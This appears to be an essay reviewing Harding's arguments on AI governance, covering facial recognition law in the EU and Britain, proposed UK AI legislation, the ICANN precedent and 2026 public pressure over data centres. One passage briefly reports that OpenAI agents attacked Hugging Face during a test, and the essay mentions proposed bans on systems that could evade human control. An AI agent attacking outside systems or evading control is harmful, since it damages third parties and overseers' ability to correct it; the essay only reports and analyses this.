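The European Parliament had wanted a complete ban, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*, but gave way in negotiations with national governments. The AI Act's ban took effect in February 2025, but police may still use the software to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. The European Commission's *Recital 35* explains that police may start using the software without approval in urgent cases. The ban does not apply to shops or to searches of recorded footage, which other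 rules cover.

Britain has no law written specifically for facial recognition, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026). At least seven public bodies share oversight of it. On 4 November 2026 the government announced a plan to replace this arrangement with a specific law, a legal code of practice and a single watchdog. The announcement, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), also mentions £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

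The government's plan for facial recognition is still vague. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed it but asked how the government would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, he was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. Proportionality is harder to judge than the fourteen-day limit on embryo research, because two reasonable police chiefs may disagree about what is proportionate.

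A ban would also have drawbacks that the 14-day rule did not have at first. The Home Office says fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in six months, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also says crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The cameras may not have caused that fall, since crime in one place can change for many reasons, but a ban would give up the benefit of the arrests.

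This creates a problem for Harding, who wants both public consultation and tighter limits on surveillance. The government did consult, and its research, which included a representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, found strong support for the technology and a demand for better safeguards. Warnock's inquiry also ended in permission with conditions, so the British plan arguably follows Warnock's example quite well, though it isn't the crackdown Harding hoped for. If she thinks people's faces should be off limits whatever the majority says, she needs an argument from individual rights as well as one from democracy.

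### Limits on use and limits on development

Facial recognition does one job, so a government can regulate it by regulating that job. The EU took the same approach when it banned "nudification" apps, which create fake sexual images of real people, with effect from 2 December 2026. A general-purpose AI model is harder to regulate this way because the same model can draft a letter or look for weaknesses in a hospital's software, and its developer can't list every use beforehand.

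Some of the danger may also come before anybody uses the system. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test, so a rule about which products a company may sell, or what customers may do with them, wouldn't have applied. Preventing that sort of accident requires rules on how companies build and test their models, and perhaps on whether they build some of them.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed both kinds of limit. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, it called for an AI bill and a new regulator. It wants to ban some uses, such as software that infers people's emotions, and to require advance approval for other high-risk systems. It would also prohibit developing very powerful systems that risk "widespread and very serious harm", including by evading human control, according to Rijo (2026),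 in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

The committee explains in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the British laws that could apply to AI do so mainly when somebody uses a system. Regulators have no power to test models before release or to block them. The government's AI Security Institute examines models, but only when their developers agree.

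The committee's ban on development has no equivalent of day 14. One candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU already presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although passing that threshold brings extra duties rather than a ban. Computation is fairly easy to count, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount, so a fixed number would gradually let more dangerous systems through. A limit based on what a model can do would be closer to the concern, but it would depend on tests that may miss an ability or go out of date. Warnock could pick an arbitrary number because embryos develop at about the same rate in different laboratories.

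The government seems unlikely to adopt the proposal soon. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in the autumn that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because copyright law makes it illegal to train the most advanced language models there. He didn't want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), thought Narayan was overstating the law. A company that trains on other people's work without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but no law forbids it to build the model. It could also train the model abroad. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November, but ministers had not published one by 1 December, when campaigners complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

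### Can deliberation keep up?

Harding admires the patience of the Warnock inquiry, but AI is changing much faster than embryology did. METR, an AI evaluation group, measures the longest software tasks that an AI system can complete at least half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

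A two-year inquiry like Warnock's would span 24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings. If the trend held, the length of task would rise by a factor of 2^6.7, or about a hundred. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so by the time the committee reported they would be handling projects of around 2,700 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work. (Over the eight years from Warnock's appointment to the 1990 Act, the same sum gives a factor of about 200 million, which is mainly a warning against extrapolating for eight years.)

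The trend may not last, and it concerns software tasks, which are only part of what matters to a regulator. But the problem has already appeared on a smaller scale. The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025 and took fourteen months, long enough for nearly four doublings. Its members acknowledge that many important developments occurred after they stopped taking evidence, and that "no report can keep pace" with AI.

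Harding can reply that a committee doesn't need to keep up with every model if it chooses principles that outlast them. It can decide that police should need a judge's permission before scanning a crowd without knowing how long a task the latest system can complete. The British embryo rules have lasted 36 years, through techniques that Warnock's committee never saw, partly because Parliament left the details to a regulator.

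Even so, Parliament had to supplement the 1990 Act, which defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. Cloning creates an embryo without fertilisation, so a court ruled in November 2001 that cloned embryos fell outside the Act. Within weeks, Parliament passed an emergency law against reproductive cloning. Higher courts later overturned the ruling. A similar gap in a law on AI could be more serious, since a developer might train and release a model before Parliament could close the gap.

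The most useful precedent for AI may be Britain's voluntary licensing authority. Between 1985 and 1991, while Parliament was deciding what to do, scientists used it to apply the 14-day rule without legal backing. The AI Security Institute also depends on cooperation and could do a similar job while politicians deliberate. But embryologists cooperated under the threat of a ban, and AI companies in Britain have little reason to fear one.

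## Internet governance and the public's part in decisions about AI

Harding concludes from the history of the internet that governments, companies, engineers and campaigners can run something important together, and that a government which abuses a technology loses authority over it. Her main example is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. ICANN uses multi-stakeholder governance, in which everyone with an interest in the rules can help write them. According to Ruth Aylett in the Morning Star, Harding hopes for a similarly independent international organisation for AI.

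### From Jon Postel to ICANN

Computers on the internet find each other by number. The domain name system lets people use names such as cam.ac.uk instead, by looking up the number for each name. Its directories are arranged in levels. The top level, called the root, is a short list of where to find the directory for each ending, such as .uk or .com. Whoever edits the root can add or remove an ending. Two competing roots could send the same name to different places, so almost everyone relies on the same one.

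In the 1980s Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, managed the root under a contract with the American government. His authority came mostly from other engineers' trust. An article on CircleID, a website about internet policy, describes this as a period of "collegial consensus" among a small community of experts. The arrangement was still informal in January 1998, when Postel asked the operators of eight root servers, the computers that publish the list, to copy it from his machine instead of from the government's contractor. All eight did. The White House made him reverse the change, which he described as a test.

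By then domain names were worth money, and companies and foreign governments wanted a say in who got them. In June 1998 the US Commerce Department invited a private non-profit body to take over, and said that the government intended to withdraw by the end of September 2000. ICANN was set up three months later, and Postel died that October. The government missed its deadline. It kept a contract with ICANN and the right to approve every change to the root, and in 2005 announced that it meant to keep that right.

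### Dubai, Snowden and the handover

Other governments had been complaining about America's special position for years. In December 2012 the UN's telecommunications agency held a conference in Dubai to revise an old treaty on international telephone traffic. Russia and several other countries proposed giving all states equal rights over internet names and addresses. They withdrew the proposal, but 55 countries, including the United States and Britain, still did not sign the final text, while 89 did.

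Harding's account on the DataFramed podcast suggests that Edward Snowden's disclosures about electronic surveillance came before the Dubai conference. The first newspaper reports appeared on 5 June 2013, almost six months after the conference ended. The order matters to her second lesson because Dubai would look like a revolt against American spying if the disclosures had come first, but the countries that wanted to end American control were already trying to do so before the disclosures.

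Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed among other things that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, relying on a law Congress had passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NSA was also obtaining foreigners' data from Google and other internet companies. In October 2013 the heads of ICANN and several other technical bodies warned that the surveillance was damaging users' trust, and called for faster progress towards international control of ICANN's work.

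The following March, the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, provided that no government or group of governments took its place. ICANN's participants spent two years agreeing a plan. Senator Ted Cruz campaigned against it and four states sued, but a judge refused to intervene. The handover took place sixteen years late, when the government's contract ran out on 1 October 2016.

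The disclosures probably hastened the American withdrawal, since they made American control of the root much harder to defend abroad. But the United States had promised in 1998 to withdraw, and its power over the root was unrelated to the NSA's access to anybody's data. It also kept most of its power to spy. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015 but left the programme involving internet companies largely unchanged, and in 2016 Britain passed a law that explicitly authorised bulk surveillance. Harding is right that a government loses trust when it abuses a technology, but the American and British governments both kept control of the technology they had abused.

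### How ICANN makes decisions

Proposals for domain name endings such as .com usually start in working groups that anyone can join. A council then votes on them. It includes people from the companies that run the endings, the companies that sell names, other businesses and non-commercial users. A board with sixteen voting members makes the final decision. Governments give advice through their own committee, and if they are unanimous, the board needs a 60% majority to reject their advice. Since 2016, the groups involved have also been able to act together to remove directors or reject a budget.

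Costerton (2024), then ICANN's interim chief executive, calls this "one of the most representative forms of policymaking". It is open, but the people with the time and money to attend meetings about domain names tend to earn their living from them. In 2000 ICANN let internet users around the world elect five of its directors. About 34,000 people voted, and ICANN soon abandoned the experiment.

The wider public has influenced ICANN from outside, though. In 2019 the charity behind the .org ending agreed to sell the business to an investment firm for more than $1.1 billion. Charities that used .org addresses campaigned against the sale, California's attorney general wrote to object, and ICANN blocked the sale in April 2020. The attorney general's letter probably had a lot of influence, because ICANN is a Californian charity and he had the power to investigate it.

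ICANN's power comes partly from contracts, under which a company that breaks the rules for selling domain names can lose its right to sell them. The rest comes from the world's network operators choosing to use the same root. No law makes them do this, but anyone who switched to another root would risk losing touch with everybody else.

### ICANN as a model for AI

Aylett objects in the Morning Star that ICANN regulates internet addresses, not how people use the internet, and she calls use "a much bigger can of worms". ICANN's bylaws support her point, since they forbid it to regulate what people publish at those addresses. A few days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to disable Russia's domain endings. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working. Most worries about AI, including Harding's own example of surveillance, are about how people use it.

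ICANN's narrow remit is probably also why so many governments and companies tolerate it. A body that decided which uses of AI were acceptable would have many more opponents. A discussion piece on CircleID asks whether AI governance could survive if one institution tried to cover both the technical layer and the social applications.

Sue Halpern, in The New York Review of Books, objects that private companies own AI and that a body like ICANN would lack a government's means of enforcement. In 1998 the American government controlled the root and was willing to hand it over. Another CircleID article counts this willingness among the lucky circumstances that made ICANN possible. No government has a comparable list of AI systems to hand over. The closest equivalent may be the supply of advanced chips, but governments that restrict chips do so for their own advantage and would be reluctant to let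 an independent body decide who gets them.

Enforcement is an even bigger difficulty than Halpern suggests. ICANN can do without a police force because its members want the same list, and a company that abandons the common root makes itself harder to find. An AI body would have to restrain companies from breaking a common safety rule, because a company that ignored it might overtake the competitors that obeyed.

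Harding offers ICANN as a possible model, without claiming that the fit is close. She hopes a community-run body could at least work out "the kinds of rules of the road" that AI needs. That hope is reasonable for some technical questions. For instance, if websites want to know whose AI agent is visiting them, somebody will have to keep a register of agents, and ICANN would be a good precedent for that. It is a much weaker precedent for deciding whether a company may release a dangerous model.

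Even some people who know ICANN well would not copy it. One hostile critic on CircleID points to its appeals process, in which claimants have won their cases and still "walked away empty-handed". The Internet Governance Project (2024), a research group, asks whether, after almost thirty years of experience, "multistakeholder" is "just a catchword". It seems to be more than that for ICANN, which took over a real power from the United States. But companies that want to avoid regulation also like the word, and it would apply equally to an AI forum in which they could block any rule.

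### What Harding asks people to do

Harding wants the public to take part in decisions about AI, including people who will never attend a meeting about internet governance. Baratunde Thurston's newsletter sums up her message as "we're all experts at living our lives". In the book and her interviews, she suggests writing to elected representatives, talking to school officials, joining a union and speaking up at work about how an employer uses AI. She asks developers to consider who a system is meant to serve before they build it.

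Mike Scialom, in a review republished by Nordot, finds these steps valid but far too weak. He calls them "a rearguard action" because he thinks AI can no longer be contained. In his view, the industry needs people for their data and doesn't care about their opinions, and politicians and companies aren't really listening either. He also quotes a passage in which Harding admits that AI surveillance is legal in most places and that companies will build more of it while customers want it. He takes this as proof that her proposed crackdown has no chance, but the passage describes what happens without new laws, which she is asking people to press for.

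Aylett complains in the Morning Star that the "we" Harding expects to apply pressure is "very much official society", and that the labour movement gets no mention as a force for democratic involvement. If Aylett means that Harding ignores unions, this is too strong, because by Scialom's account the book tells readers to join one, and Harding also recommends them in interviews. But Harding treats a union mainly as somewhere for an individual to be heard, while Aylett is thinking of organisations with programmes of their own, such as the Trades Union Congress, which has drafted a bill on AI at work.

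Harding's choice of histories lends some support to Aylett's point, because the people who make the decisions in them are mostly presidents, philosophers and engineers. Fernandez Rysavy reads the same cases as examples of inclusive consensus-building. That description fits ICANN's working groups to some extent, but hardly anybody outside the field knows they exist.

Unions have also won limits on the use of AI, which letters to politicians rarely achieve. In May 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike, partly to restrict AI-generated scripts, as Halpern notes in The New York Review of Books. The contract they won that September barred studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. The writers could win this because studios needed them, which isn't true of every worker whose job AI threatens.

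Developers have sometimes had the same advantage. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. The protest worked for almost seven years, longer than one would expect from Scialom's pessimism, but a company's promise is much easier to undo than an Act of Parliament.

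### Public pressure in 2025 and 2026

When Halpern reviewed the book in 2024, more than 70% of Americans wanted safety standards for AI, and she concluded that "public concern is no match for corporate dollars". American politics since then has tested her claim fairly well, mostly because of data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Residents object to the electricity and water the centres use. In a Gallup poll of March 2026, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 71% of respondents opposed having one built locally.

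This opposition has stopped some construction. By July, according to Brookings (2026), it had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars. It has also changed what politicians say. In August Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, came out for a one-year moratorium on new data centres, though his party's president was promoting them. (He lost anyway.)

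*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) records that on 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. The result is impressive, even though such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Ordinary people did roughly what Harding recommends, and in most of these places they got what they voted for.

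Voting against a data centre doesn't always stop it from being built. In August 2025, after weeks of public pressure, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted seven to none to reject a data centre linked to Amazon. The project then went ahead through the county and a state utility regulator, according to State of AI. Companies can also move to another state or country. And blocking a data centre doesn't decide what AI may be used for, which is the decision Harding most wants the public to make.

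The congressional elections on the same day are harder to interpret. Democrats won both houses, and 56% of voters told an exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But more people named other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters in an earlier poll named AI or data centres as their single most important issue. Both findings can be true because a voter can have several major concerns but only one that comes first. They suggest that AI added to a general discontent with the government and decided few congressional races by itself.

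The campaign spending wasn't a simple contest between the public and the companies either. Gage counts $72.3 million of spending by political groups focused on AI. Groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million, and industry groups opposed to it spent $27.9 million. But Anthropic had given $40 million to one network on the side of regulation. Another group on that side, Guardrails Alliance, drew on AI workers and two unions of teachers and academics, so organised labour did have a part in the campaign. All five of its targets in the general election lost, but most of its targets were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

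The election may matter more for what Congress does next. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think the Democrats will probably divide over what to do, because their winning candidates varied widely and agreed on little.

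Public anger has failed to produce a law before. From 2018 Congress spent about four years questioning the heads of social media companies and passed almost nothing. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, blames this partly on the lack of a coherent goal, since nobody could agree on what would make social media safe. Juries and state attorneys general eventually did more. In 2026 the states won a settlement of roughly $17 billion from Meta and limits on teenagers' use of its services. This offers Harding some encouragement, because it shows that democratic institutions can act when a legislature doesn't, but the settlement came long after the public first got angry.

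The local votes on data centres avoided the problem that Newton describes. People in Edgewater, Florida, were voting on whether to put a ban in the city's charter, so they knew exactly what they would get. Anyone who follows Harding's advice to write to a representative will need a similarly specific request, but her four principles don't include one apart from her call for a crackdown on surveillance.
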